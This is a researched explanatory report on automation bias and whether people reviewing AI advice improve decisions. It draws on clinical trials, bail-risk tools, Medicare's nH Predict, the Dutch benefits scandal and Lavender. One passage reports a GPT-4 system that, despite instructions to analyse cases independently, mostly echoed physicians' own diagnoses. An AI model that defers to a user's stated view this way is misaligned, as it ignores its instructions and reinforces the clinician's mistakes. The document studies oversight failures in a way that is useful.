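Both measures leave out cases where the person and the AI agreed from the start. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) notes that these cases do not clearly show whether the person relied on the AI. Someone who always follows the AI has a RAIR of 100% and an RSR of 0%, and someone who always ignores it has the reverse. A person who could always tell good advice from bad would score 100% on both. The last column of the table gives the number of decisions of each kind in the study by Chanda and colleagues.

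| First answer | AI advice | Final answer | What the person did | Decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Accepted good advice | 110 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Rejected good advice | 61 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Resisted bad advice | 31 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Gave up a right answer | 17 |

RAIR was therefore 110 out of 171, or 64.3%, and RSR was 31 out of 48, or 64.6%. The physicians did not follow CORA blindly. They got more answers wrong by rejecting good advice (61) than by accepting bad advice (17), mainly because CORA was right in most of the disagreements. A hospital that responded to this study by telling its doctors to be more sceptical of the AI might well lower their accuracy.

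The physicians relied on CORA much more when they thought its citations supported its answer. When they judged that none of the passages did, RAIR was 34% and RSR was 92%. When they judged that at least one did, RAIR was 77% and RSR was 35%. So when CORA was wrong but at least one passage seemed to support its answer, physicians who had started with the right answer gave it up in 15 of 23 cases.

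The physicians had some reason to be swayed by a citation. CORA answered 92.9% of questions correctly when most raters found a supporting passage, and 65.8% when they did not. But a passage can be about the right disease or drug without establishing the answer, and Chanda and colleagues think physicians could not reliably tell the difference. The physicians also gave too much weight to a missing citation. When no passage seemed supportive and one side of a disagreement was right, CORA was right 50 times and the physician 25 times, but the physicians accepted CORA's answer in only 17 of those 50 cases.

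The study does not establish that the citations caused any of this. For each passage, the researchers asked the physicians, "Does this cited text contain enough information that supports the LLM's answer?" They told the physicians to set aside whether they thought the answer was correct, hid the names of the sources and highlighted the relevant sentences. However, the physicians judged the passages after seeing CORA's answer, and one who was already starting to agree with it may have been more inclined to say that the passages supported it. An experiment that assigned good and bad citations at random could rule this out.

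The RSR figures are also imprecise because they rest on only 48 decisions. The 35% could plausibly be anything from 17% to 53%. Every physician saw CORA's answer with citations, so part of the overall gain in accuracy may have come simply from thinking about the question twice.

### Selective adherence

People may also follow the same advice about one person and doubt it about another. The public administration researchers Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc showed participants a prediction of a teacher's performance that other evidence contradicted. Some participants believed the prediction came from an algorithm, and others believed it came from a human expert. The first group followed the prediction no more than the second, so the researchers found no automation bias in the sense of special deference to machines. Sánchez describes a similar result in medicine: the same wrong advice reduced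 physicians' accuracy about equally whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert.

In a second experiment, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, again whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert. The researchers call this *selective adherence*. They did not find it in a later experiment with Dutch civil servants, conducted shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, in which Dutch authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm. They suggest that the scandal had made civil servants more alert to bias. It is therefore uncertain how common selective adherence is among officials in ordinary times.

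If it is common, the benefits agency's averages could hide a serious problem. Suppose its caseworkers override one high score in five, which looks like healthy scepticism. If they mostly do so for claimants who resemble themselves, their review corrects the model's errors for some people but not others. The agency would need to compare overrides across groups of claimants to find out.

### Explanations

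One common proposal is to have the AI explain its advice. An explanation can give the person deciding something to check, but experiments have mostly found that explanations make people follow the AI more often without making them better at spotting its errors.

*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that explanations with examples led to higher relative AI reliance (RAIR), which measures how often people switch from a wrong answer to correct AI advice, than explanations that only listed the features behind a prediction. But examples led to lower relative self-reliance (RSR), which measures how often people keep a correct answer when the AI's advice is wrong, than no explanation at all. *Explain To Decide* (2023), a review, describes an experiment in which explanations affected RAIR but had no significant effect on RSR. The two results conflict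 on whether explanations weaken people's resistance to wrong advice, but neither found that explanations strengthened it.

Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with help from an AI that was right 75% of the time. Written explanations made participants more accurate but did not help them override wrong advice. This can happen because people who follow a mostly correct AI more often will be right more often, even if they are no better at telling when it is wrong.

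Mishra and colleagues also showed some participants the AI's two underlying assessments, one based on photographs of the car and one on its specifications. Participants followed the advice more when the two assessments agreed, although the researchers had selected the cars so that agreement was unrelated to whether the AI was right. When the assessments conflicted, seeing the conflict did not change people's decisions.

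Looking at the evidence behind an AI's answer may affect how much people rely on the AI differently from reading its explanations. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that people who used the explanations tended to report relying on the system more, while those who used the underlying evidence tended to report relying on it less. These are correlations, and sceptical people may have been more likely to look at the evidence in the first place.

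### Deciding before seeing the advice

The agency could hide the score until the caseworker has recorded her own view. This is a form of *cognitive forcing*, which means making people think before they can accept advice. According to Mishra and colleagues, earlier research shows that it reduces over-reliance but takes people more effort.

Answering before seeing the AI's advice is not enough to keep people from being misled by it. All the physicians in the study by Chanda and colleagues answered first, and they still gave up 17 of the 48 right answers that CORA contradicted. They might have given up more if they had seen CORA's answer at once, but the study had no group that did so. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* asked radiology residents why they had changed their first assessment of a mammogram after seeing an AI's output. Some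 had changed their rating because the AI drew attention to something they had overlooked, and others because they trusted the AI more than themselves. When residents changed only their confidence, the main reason was trust in the AI.

Deciding first may also make people stick to a mistake. Sánchez describes a trial in which access to GPT-4 did not measurably improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning. The researchers suggested that physicians had dismissed correct advice because it contradicted their first impression, but they did not test this. Still, however people respond to the advice, recording their first answers gives the agency the data to calculate RAIR and RSR for its own staff.

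### Training and warnings

All 44 physicians in the flawed-advice trial had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. The course did not fully protect them, though it may have helped. As Sánchez notes, the trial had no untrained comparison group, so it cannot show whether training works. There is better evidence that knowing the subject helps. In all three imaging experiments, more experienced readers resisted wrong advice better than less experienced ones. But that expertise takes more than 20 hours to teach, and people who rely on AI for years may lose some of it.

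The evidence conflicts on whether warnings help. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review, describes clinicians who followed wrong advice about chest X-rays even after being told that the system was unreliable. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer trial in which 72 AI-trained physicians received six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. Half of the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a red, amber or green light. Their reasoning scores were 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half's, with a plausible range from 1.4 to 13.9.

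One likely reason for the difference is that a red light marks which advice to doubt, while a general warning does not. But the trial tested the benchmark figure and the light together, so it cannot show which helped. The lights are also AI advice, based on the average judgement of three other LLMs. If those models make the same mistake as ChatGPT, the physician sees a green light beside a wrong answer, which might mislead them just as an irrelevant citation might.

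### Accountability

People may check advice more carefully if they expect to answer for the result. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* cites research in which accountability to others reduced automation bias, and *Computer Says No* (2021) concludes that people who feel accountable examine their decisions more thoroughly and consider more information. Dratsch also recommends making users feel accountable, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Accuracy*, but his mammography experiment did not test whether this helps.

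The effect probably depends on what people expect to be held accountable for. Like the recruiting director whom Lee and colleagues interviewed, a caseworker who has to defend only her overrides has a motive to follow the score even when she doubts it. If the agency also asks her to give reasons for following the score, she has more reason to open the file.

People need time to read the AI's advice. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* reports that time pressure and complex tasks may increase over-reliance. *Computer Says No* reports that reducing operators' mental load can lessen automation bias.

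## Do a person and an AI together decide better than either alone?

On average, people decide better with AI advice than without it, but they often do no better than the AI alone. They sometimes adopt its mistakes and sometimes reject its right answers, so an accurate model does not guarantee accurate decisions. A benefits agency that buys a fraud model should check whether its caseworkers decide better with the model's advice than without it, and whether they decide better than the model would alone. If they do no better than the model, their review takes time without making decisions more accurate, though it may still give the claimant someone who can answer for the decision.

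### A formula for joint accuracy

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, give a formula for the accuracy of a person who forms a view on a yes-or-no question, sees the AI's answer and then decides:

accuracy = pH × pAI + pH × (1 − pAI) × (1 − FAR) + (1 − pH) × pAI × HR

- pH is the person's accuracy without the AI.
- pAI is the AI's accuracy without the person.
- HR, the *hit rate*, is RAIR: how often a person who was first wrong switches to the AI's right answer.
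- FAR, the *false alarm rate*, is 1 − RSR: how often a person who was first right switches to the AI's wrong answer.

The three terms cover the three ways to end up with the right answer: both were right from the start, the person was right and resisted bad advice, or the person was wrong and accepted good advice. There is no term for both being wrong, because they then agree, and the formula assumes that people keep an answer the AI agrees with. It also assumes *independence*, meaning the person is as likely to be right when the AI is wrong as when it is right.

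Suppose caseworkers judge 75% of claims correctly on their own and the model judges 85% correctly. The table compares two groups of caseworkers, one sceptical of the model and one trusting. Their hit and false alarm rates come from the 46 physicians in the study by Chanda and colleagues. The sceptical group has the physicians' rates from cases where they saw no supporting citation, and the trusting group has their rates from the other cases.

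| For every 10,000 claims | Sceptical (HR 34%, FAR 8%) | Trusting (HR 77%, FAR 65%) |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworker and AI both right from the start | 6,375 | 6,375 |
| Caseworker resists wrong advice | 1,035 | 394 |
| Caseworker accepts right advice | 723 | 1,636 |
| **Right decisions in total** | **8,133** | **8,405** |
| Caseworker gives up a right answer for wrong advice | 90 | 731 |

The sceptical group is right about 81.3% of the time and the trusting group about 84.1%. Both do better than the 75% they would manage alone but worse than the model's 85%. The trusting group is more accurate, even though it follows wrong advice about eight times as often, because the model is right in 2,125 of the 3,250 disagreements. An agency that tracked only average accuracy would see an improvement but miss the rise in errors that its caseworkers would not have made alone.

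The trusting caseworkers score lower than the sceptical ones at telling good advice from bad, 0.35 against 0.99. Berger and colleagues calculate this score as z(HR) − z(FAR), where HR is the percentage of good advice a person accepts, FAR is the percentage of bad advice they accept, and z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve. Someone who accepts good and bad advice equally often scores zero.

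Whether the agency should prefer the trusting group depends on who suffers from the errors. The trusting group corrects 914 more of its own mistakes than the sceptical group does, but it also makes 641 more new ones. Suppose the corrected mistakes were all missed frauds and the new ones were all wrongful suspensions, which the agency, in setting its threshold, counted as three times as bad. The trusting group would then do more harm, even though it is more accurate.

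### What it takes to beat the AI

Subtracting pAI from the formula shows when the person adds something. The pair is more accurate than the AI alone when

pH × (1 − pAI) × (1 − FAR) > (1 − pH) × pAI × (1 − HR)

The left side is the share of cases in which the person corrects the AI, and the right side is the share in which the person overrules it when it was right. In the example, caseworkers have 1,125 chances to correct the AI and 2,125 chances to overrule it wrongly. To do at least as well as the AI alone, their rate of resisting wrong advice must therefore be at least 1.89 times their rate of rejecting right advice. Both groups fall short. The sceptical group resists 92% of wrong advice and rejects 66% of right advice, a ratio of 1.39. The trusting group resists 35% and rejects 23%, a ratio of 1.52. Caseworkers who accepted right advice as often as the trusting group and resisted wrong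 advice as often as the sceptical group would be right 90.5% of the time.

If people accept good and bad advice at the same rate r, the formula reduces to (1 − r) × pH + r × pAI. Their accuracy with advice then lies between their accuracy alone and the AI's, so it cannot exceed the better of the two, whatever the value of r. The requirement also gets stricter as models improve. If the model were right 95% of the time, a caseworker who rejected more than about 16% of its right answers would be less accurate than the model alone, even if she caught all its mistakes.

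People and AI probably don't err independently, because the same cases can be hard for both. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) provides incidental evidence of this. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 voice consultations with simulated patients. An AI suggested diagnoses in every consultation, but the doctors could see them in only some. When the AI was wrong, doctors who could not see its suggestion gave the same wrong diagnosis 38.8% of the time, compared with 55.8% for doctors who could see it, though the difference may be due to chance. Overall, the doctors' lists of up to three diagnoses included the right one in 62.3% of consultations without the AI's suggestions and 74.6% with them.

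A reviewer can correct fewer of a model's errors when they both tend to get the same cases wrong. If the caseworkers and the model were both wrong on 10% of claims, rather than the 3.75% expected if their errors were independent, the caseworkers would be right on only a third of the claims the model got wrong. To improve on the model, they would then have to resist wrong advice at more than three times the rate at which they rejected right advice, instead of 1.89 times.

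### A second person instead of advice

Berger and colleagues suggest not showing people the AI's answer. In their procedure, the *hybrid confirmation tree*, a person and an AI judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer stands; otherwise, a second person judges the case, also without advice, and breaks the tie. People need to be good at the task, but they don't need to be good at judging advice.

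In the formula, the second person's accuracy replaces both HR and 1 − FAR. With caseworkers at 75% and a model at 85%, the procedure is 88.1% accurate, and the agency needs a second caseworker for 32.5% of claims. If independence holds, the procedure is more accurate than the AI whenever the square of a person's odds of being right exceeds the AI's odds. A caseworker who is right 75% of the time has odds of 3 to 1, or 9 to 1 squared, so two such caseworkers can improve on any model that is less than 90% accurate.

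To test the procedure, Berger and colleagues reused ten datasets from earlier studies, with over 41,000 judgements on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer, spotting deepfakes and predicting rearrest. They paired up people's unaided answers in every possible way and calculated what each pair would have decided with the AI. The tie-break procedure was more accurate than AI advice in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, and by about 4.5 points overall. In 16 comparisons with AI advice that came with an explanation, it did better in 11 and worse in three. All three came from a task in which people had to spot fake hotel reviews and did little better than chance.

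| When the AI disagreed with the first person | Advised people who ended up right | Tie-breakers who were right |
|---|---|---|
| AI right (21% of all cases) | 34% | 71% |
| AI wrong (13% of all cases) | 80% | 47% |

Tie-breaking therefore lets more of the AI's mistakes through than advice does. It is still more accurate overall because the AI was right in 77% of cases and people who received advice were too reluctant to change their minds. This is the same trade-off as the one between the trusting and sceptical caseworkers.

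The 47% also shows that the judgements were not independent, since tie-breakers did much worse on cases the AI got wrong. These averages imply that tie-breaking was right in about 77% of all cases, no better than the AI alone, though the result varied between datasets. There is good evidence that the procedure improves on advice, but much weaker evidence that it improves on the AI. The study also does not show how people would behave if they knew that a colleague might overrule them.

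The procedure also takes more staff time, because between 20% and 49% of cases needed a second person, depending on the dataset. Berger and colleagues suggest saving the most skilled people for this role. In the benefits agency, a junior caseworker could handle every claim and a senior one only the disputed claims. A claimant might then lose his payments even though the junior caseworker wanted to continue them, and he could reasonably ask the senior caseworker why she disagreed.

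### Comparisons with the AI alone

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of many earlier experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone. It is easier to tell which is better in hindsight than in advance, and the AI systems in these experiments are now old, but newer research has not overturned the finding. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed studies of clinicians using language models. In the studies that compared clinicians using AI with AI alone, the clinicians did not consistently do better.

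Many trials compare people using AI only with people working without it. In O'Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues' *A large language model for complex cardiology care* (2026), each of 107 patients with suspected inherited heart disease was assessed by two of nine general cardiologists, one with an AI system and one without. Specialists who did not know which assessment was which found clinically significant errors in 13.1% of those made with the AI and 24.3% of those made without it. This is a large benefit for hospitals that lack such specialists, but the trial does not show whether the cardiologists improved on the AI's own assessments.

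### Who should go first?

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) gave 70 US physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. One group saw the AI's diagnoses before giving their own. The other group answered first, using ordinary resources such as medical websites, then saw the AI's analysis and could revise their answers. In both groups, the AI could also compare its view with the physician's and critique each diagnosis.

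| Who assessed the case | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians with ordinary resources | 75% |
| Physicians, with the AI as second opinion | 82% |
| Physicians, with the AI as first opinion | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

These scores measure the quality of a physician's reasoning as well as the diagnosis, so they do not fit directly into the accuracy formula. Physicians who used the AI in either order scored clearly higher than those with ordinary resources, and neither group differed significantly from the AI alone. The three-point gap between the two orders could also be due to chance, since the trial had enough cases to detect a ten-point gap but not a three-point one. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, physicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher, with a plausible range from 1.1 to 16.

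This seems to conflict with the advice to let people decide before they see the AI's answer. One possible reason is that the order also affected the AI. Physicians in the second-opinion group pasted in the case together with their own answers. The researchers had instructed the AI to analyse each case independently before considering the physician's view, but the list from that analysis contained all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of the cases checked. In the first-opinion group, where the AI had not seen anyone's answers, its list contained all three diagnoses from a matched physician in only 3%. If the AI repeats a physician's mistake, it cannot correct it, and its agreement may make the physician more confident.

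*Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) examines the same effect in eight models from five companies, and describes a clinician's reasoning as an intervention that can make the AI's later advice better or worse. A hospital could avoid the problem by running the AI on the case before anyone types an opinion and hiding the result until the physician has answered. Everett and colleagues did not test this arrangement but relied on a written instruction to keep the AI independent, which evidently was not enough.

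The design of the tool may also matter. In the earlier trial that Sánchez describes, access to ordinary GPT-4 did not measurably help physicians, although the AI alone had a median score of 92%. Everett and colleagues used the same cases and scoring, and they credit their customised version for the difference. However, *From Tool to Teammate* (2025), an earlier version of their paper, reports that 32% of physicians in the first trial had never used generative AI, compared with 8% in the second. Experience with generative AI could therefore explain part of the gain.

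### A risk score shown to judges

Most of these experiments used written cases with known answers. Real decisions are harder to assess because a decision can prevent anyone from learning whether it was right. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, faced this problem in a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. Soon after an arrest, a judge decides whether to require cash bail or release the person on a promise to return. A tool called the Public Safety Assessment uses age and criminal history to score the risk that the person will miss court or commit a new crime, and local rules turn the scores into a recommendation. The judge saw the scores and recommendation for a random selection of cases.

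A judge can make two kinds of mistake here. The judge can release someone who then misses court or commits a crime, which researchers can see in the records, or require bail from someone who would have done neither, which nobody can observe. Because of random selection, the cases with and without the score should contain about the same share of people who would cause trouble if released. If the judge releases fewer of these people after seeing the score, the judge must be requiring bail from more of them. The change in unnecessary bail therefore equals the change in the overall bail rate plus the change in bad releases, and researchers can observe both. For example, if the bail rate stays the same and bad releases fall by two percentage points, unnecessary bail must also fall by two points.

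Ben-Michael and colleagues reported in 2024 that, in interim data on 1,891 first arrests, the judge's decision differed from the tool's recommendation in 30.1% of cases when the judge had not seen it and in 24.5% when the judge had. So the tool influenced decisions, but the judge's error rate did not change. The tool alone would have done worse than the judge, mainly because it recommended bail for too many people who would have caused no trouble. A large language model also did worse than the judge.

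A second trial, in Utah, shows how much the effect can depend on the setting. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports on 9,855 cases that judges decided from paper files, without a hearing. In Wisconsin, the tool's recommendations were usually harsher than the judge's decisions when the two differed, but in Utah the judges' decisions were much harsher than the tool's recommendations. Of all cases decided without the tool's advice, 52.7% were ones in which the judge required cash bail and the tool recommended release. With the advice, the figure was 46.1%. The tool calculates its scores the same way in both places, but the local rules that turn scores into recommendations differ.

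Imai and colleagues also argue that such scores predict what someone will do if released, but the judge also needs to know whether bail would change that. Some people would commit another crime with or without bail, and bail might make others more likely to commit one, so a high score alone is not a good reason to require bail. The benefits agency has the same problem if its model correctly identifies likely fraud but a letter would have stopped the fraud just as well as a suspension.

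In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) reviewed the research on AI in criminal courts and concluded that these tools have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. If judges rarely act on a tool's output, its accuracy cannot improve decisions much and its bias does less damage.

### What a test of the model can predict

Vendors usually test a model alone, by giving it complete cases and counting its right answers. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, compared such a test with how people did when using the same models. They gave 1,298 members of the public descriptions of medical situations and asked what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek. Some used one of three language models, and the others used whatever source they liked. The models alone named a relevant condition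 in 94.9% of cases. People using them did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than the people without them.

The models had the full description when they worked alone, but in conversation they had only what the person typed. Some people left out important symptoms, and some did not use a correct suggestion. The models are no longer current, and a newer model's questions might be better. But a test that supplies the whole case cannot measure the quality of those questions, however high the model scores.

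A test of the model alone therefore estimates pAI, and does so reliably only if the test cases resemble the real ones. That may be enough for an agency that wants to know what would happen if it let the model decide. The test also helps identify the kinds of case in which the model's advice is likely to be wrong. It doesn't measure how often caseworkers will accept right or wrong advice, or whether they make the same mistakes as the model. Two agencies could buy the same 85% accurate model and employ caseworkers who are equally accurate on their own, yet one could decide 81% of cases correctly and the other 90%.

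The agency could measure the missing quantities by recording caseworkers' answers on closed claims before and after they see the advice. This would also show how many mistakes the caseworkers and the model both make. But staff who know they are being tested may be more careful than those with eight minutes and a backlog, so the agency would still need to check real decisions.

Better decisions may not lead to better results for the people affected. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* describes a large trial in which a generative AI tool improved clinicians' decisions but did not significantly change their patients' short-term outcomes.

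## How do institutions limit what the person at the end can decide?

A caseworker who can tell good advice from bad in a test may still follow almost every score at work. Her agency decides how many claims she handles, what she can see about each score and what consequences she faces for disagreeing. Even if she keeps the formal power to reject the advice, the agency can make rejecting it so slow or risky that she routinely approves it.

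Suppose she must close 60 claims in an eight-hour day, all with a score of 0.82. Suspending payments on a claim takes her six minutes. Continuing them takes 26, because she has to telephone the claimant, write a justification and get a supervisor's signature. Suspending all 60 would take six hours, and each claim she continues instead adds 20 minutes, so she has time to continue only six. Nobody at the agency chose this limit, which results from the workload and the paperwork. About 11 of the 60 claimants are honest, so she will suspend about five honest people even if she can recognise all 11.

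### A predicted length of stay

The best-documented example comes from Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for older and disabled people. Private insurers run a version of it called Medicare Advantage, and several of them pay a company called naviHealth to manage members' care after a hospital stay. Its tool, nH Predict, compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with those of six million earlier patients to estimate how many days the patient will need in a nursing home.

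Ross and Herman (2023), reporters at the health news site STAT, describe the case of Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder and an allergy to pain medicine. In 2019, nH Predict estimated that she would be ready to leave in 16.6 days. A naviHealth physician cited that estimate in asserting that she no longer qualified. Two days later, on the 17th day, her insurer, Security Health Plan, stopped paying. According to her medical notes, she could not dress, use the bathroom or push a walker without help. More than a year later, a federal judge called the insurer's decision "at best, speculative" and ruled that it owed her for more than three weeks of treatment.

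UnitedHealth Group, the largest US health insurer, bought naviHealth in 2020. Former employees told Ross and Herman that managers then began to treat the predicted discharge date as a target. According to internal documents, care coordinators, the nurses and therapists who follow patients' progress, were to keep stays within 3% of the predicted days in 2022 and within 1% in 2023. The 2023 target explicitly included short stays, such as those of patients who soon returned to hospital. The 2022 document did not mention them, so the target may have tightened less than it appears.

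The company measured the target across all of a coordinator's patients, so ten patients with 100 predicted days between them could stay for a total of 101. One coordinator had 27 patients. If nH Predict predicted 17 days for each, their stays could exceed the predictions by 4.6 days in total, and a single patient who needed another week of intravenous antibiotics would exceed that allowance. If the predictions were right on average but actual stays varied around them with a standard deviation of eight days, a coordinator who never shortened a stay would still miss the target for such a group about 46% of the time by chance.

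NaviHealth told STAT that the target used company-wide data and was one of several measures of performance. It said supervisors would look into why a coordinator missed the target but would not apply it to an individual patient's care. Former coordinators remembered it differently. Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist, said her supervisors watched the figure closely. NaviHealth fired her in 2023 for missing her goals, which included the length-of-stay target and paperwork deadlines. She blamed the late paperwork on her caseload. The coordinator with 27 patients had 40 in one recent week and said it was impossible to process them all properly.

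Disagreeing with the prediction also took work. When coordinators repeatedly tried to extend stays, managers asked whether they needed retraining, and when patients appealed, managers asked what had gone wrong. A training document included a suggested reply to nursing homes that thought a discharge was unsafe: the prediction already allowed for the severity of similar patients' conditions, so "Why would this patient be any different?" This reply puts the burden of proof on whoever disagrees with the estimate. In Lee and colleagues' terms for workplace AI, the tool had moved from assistant to manager, a role in which its recommendation becomes the expected course of action.

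Such a target also makes the tool harder to evaluate. If staff work to discharge patients on the predicted date, actual stays will match the predictions even when the predictions are too short. If these shortened stays enter the tool's database, they could make later predictions shorter still. NaviHealth has published no study of how well nH Predict performs.

### The insurer's reply

UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) gives a different account, in which coordinators may approve care but may not deny it. If a coordinator cannot establish that a patient qualifies, she refers the case to a physician, who reviews the clinical records and applies Medicare's criteria without relying on nH Predict. The tool helps families and staff plan for discharge and helps coordinators choose when to review a case, although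 coordinators set the final schedule themselves. The company says it does not pay physicians according to how many requests they approve or deny.

The target could still affect who gets care even if much of this is true. A physician sees a case only when a coordinator refers it, and the coordinator has a reason to refer patients whose stays could make her miss the target. She also assembles the records and can recommend a denial. The physician therefore makes the final decision on a case selected and prepared by someone under pressure to end the stay.

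It is also unclear how much the physicians read. NaviHealth has about 122 physicians, and about 2,000 coordinators and other reviewers can refer cases to them. In 2021, staff complained that one physician kept overturning their recommendations to continue care, including for patients who still needed intravenous antibiotics. According to Ross and Herman, a supervisor replied that the physician "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing." A senior naviHealth manager told them that the company knew of no such complaints and trained its physicians to read every document.

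These accounts come from a few former employees and a selection of documents, so they cannot show how often physicians deferred to the estimate. Some of those employees found nH Predict useful for understanding what patients needed and objected only to how managers used it.

### Where the litigation stands

Families of patients sued UnitedHealth in federal court in Minnesota in November 2023. Their *Complaint* (2023) alleges that the company deliberately used the targets to limit employees' freedom to depart from the prediction. The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old who broke his leg and ankle. The insurer paid for about 19 days of his rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*.

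News reports about the case often say that nH Predict has a 90% error rate. HEALTH CARE un-covered traces the figure to the plaintiffs' claim that about 90% of appealed denials were overturned. The plaintiffs also say that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Those patients probably had the strongest cases, so their success rate can't be used to estimate how many of the other denials were wrong.

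In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. He let two contract claims continue, which depend on whether UnitedHealth kept its written promise to members that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make coverage decisions. The court may therefore never decide whether a 1% target is acceptable in itself.

UnitedHealth argued that coordinators' performance measures were irrelevant because coordinators cannot deny care. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota rejected this argument in March in its *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) and required the company to disclose the measures. UnitedHealth must also hand over documents about the tool's goals and about its internal AI Review Board, and identify the staff involved in ending coverage for 300 members. It does not have to disclose the tool's source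 code. The order cites a Senate report's finding that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and its tool, nH Predict, in 2019. Because UnitedHealth began using both at the same time, the increase doesn't show how much the tool contributed.

No court has yet decided whether nH Predict replaced physicians' judgement. Elkins (2026), in *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to let them sue on behalf of all affected members, and set a trial-ready date of about 6 December 2027. In August 2026, UnitedHealth sought to add a defence based on the filing of its premiums with regulators. The *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026) objects that the company could have raised this defence in 2023.

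### Flagged without a reason

NaviHealth's coordinators at least knew what the tool had predicted and roughly how, but officials in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal had to review files without being told why a model had selected them. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how the tax authority used a self-learning model to score benefit applications for risk and sent those with the highest scores to staff for manual review. One factor in the score was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality.

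An official who knows that a file is high-risk, but not why, cannot clear the applicant by ruling out a specific suspicion, so she may keep looking until she finds some fault. In the Netherlands, the authority could reclaim a whole year's benefit over a missing signature or an unpaid contribution, and it pushed many families into debt. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

If staff had been able to see nationality among the reasons for a score, they would have had something specific to object to. That would not have prevented all of this. Under the authority's reading of the law, which the courts upheld for years, a small error could cost a family the full benefit, and many families came under suspicion through ordinary fraud investigations.

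### Twenty seconds for a target

Armed forces use AI to analyse intelligence and suggest whom or what to attack, with a person approving each target. In 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham, citing six Israeli intelligence officers, reported in +972 Magazine that Israel's military had used a system called Lavender to mark as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that it was a man, although the officers understood that the system was wrong in about 10% of cases. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and said its information systems were only tools for analysts, who must make independent checks.

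If the officers' account is accurate, the check would stop an attack on a woman the system had marked in error, but not on a male civilian who resembled a militant in the data. More conscientious officers would not have solved this problem unless commanders had also given them more time and other evidence.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, holds that AI should support, and must not replace, human judgement in decisions to use force. It says people must make the legal assessments themselves, such as whether a target is a civilian, and need enough time and information to do so. In 2023, the ICRC's president and the UN Secretary-General called on states to agree by 2026 on a treaty on autonomous weapons, which the ICRC defines as weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention. A treaty limited to those weapons would not cover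 a system in which a person approves the targets, even if the approval takes 20 seconds.

### Does requiring human review make matters worse?

Governments often respond to such cases by requiring a person to review the AI's output. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green examined 41 such policies and argued that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect of them, partly because of automation bias. He also argued that the policies make flawed tools seem acceptable, because an agency can answer criticism of a model by pointing to the person who checks it. Responsibility then moves towards frontline staff and away from the officials who chose the model and the company that built it.

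Green proposes that before an agency uses an algorithm, it should have to show that the algorithm is appropriate for the decision at all and produce evidence that people can oversee it in the way proposed. The public could then examine this justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval. The benefits agency would have to test whether caseworkers with eight minutes and a backlog catch wrong scores, and publish the results, rather than simply state that a caseworker reviews every score.

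This would expose many weak arrangements before they hurt anyone, but approval takes time, and delay does harm if the existing process is worse than the proposed one. An agency could also pass the test with a light workload and then increase the workload, so the approval would need to cover working conditions and lapse if they changed.

There is still a good case for having someone review each decision. A nurse at the bedside can notice that a patient has caught pneumonia in her second week, which a prediction made from admission records cannot take into account. US law recognises this to some extent. Ross and Herman cite a 1987 ruling, *Fox v. Bowen*, that nursing-home patients have a right to an individual assessment of their need for therapy. Medicare's regulators also told insurers that, from 2024, they must base decisions on each patient's circumstances and not on an algorithm that ignores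 those circumstances.

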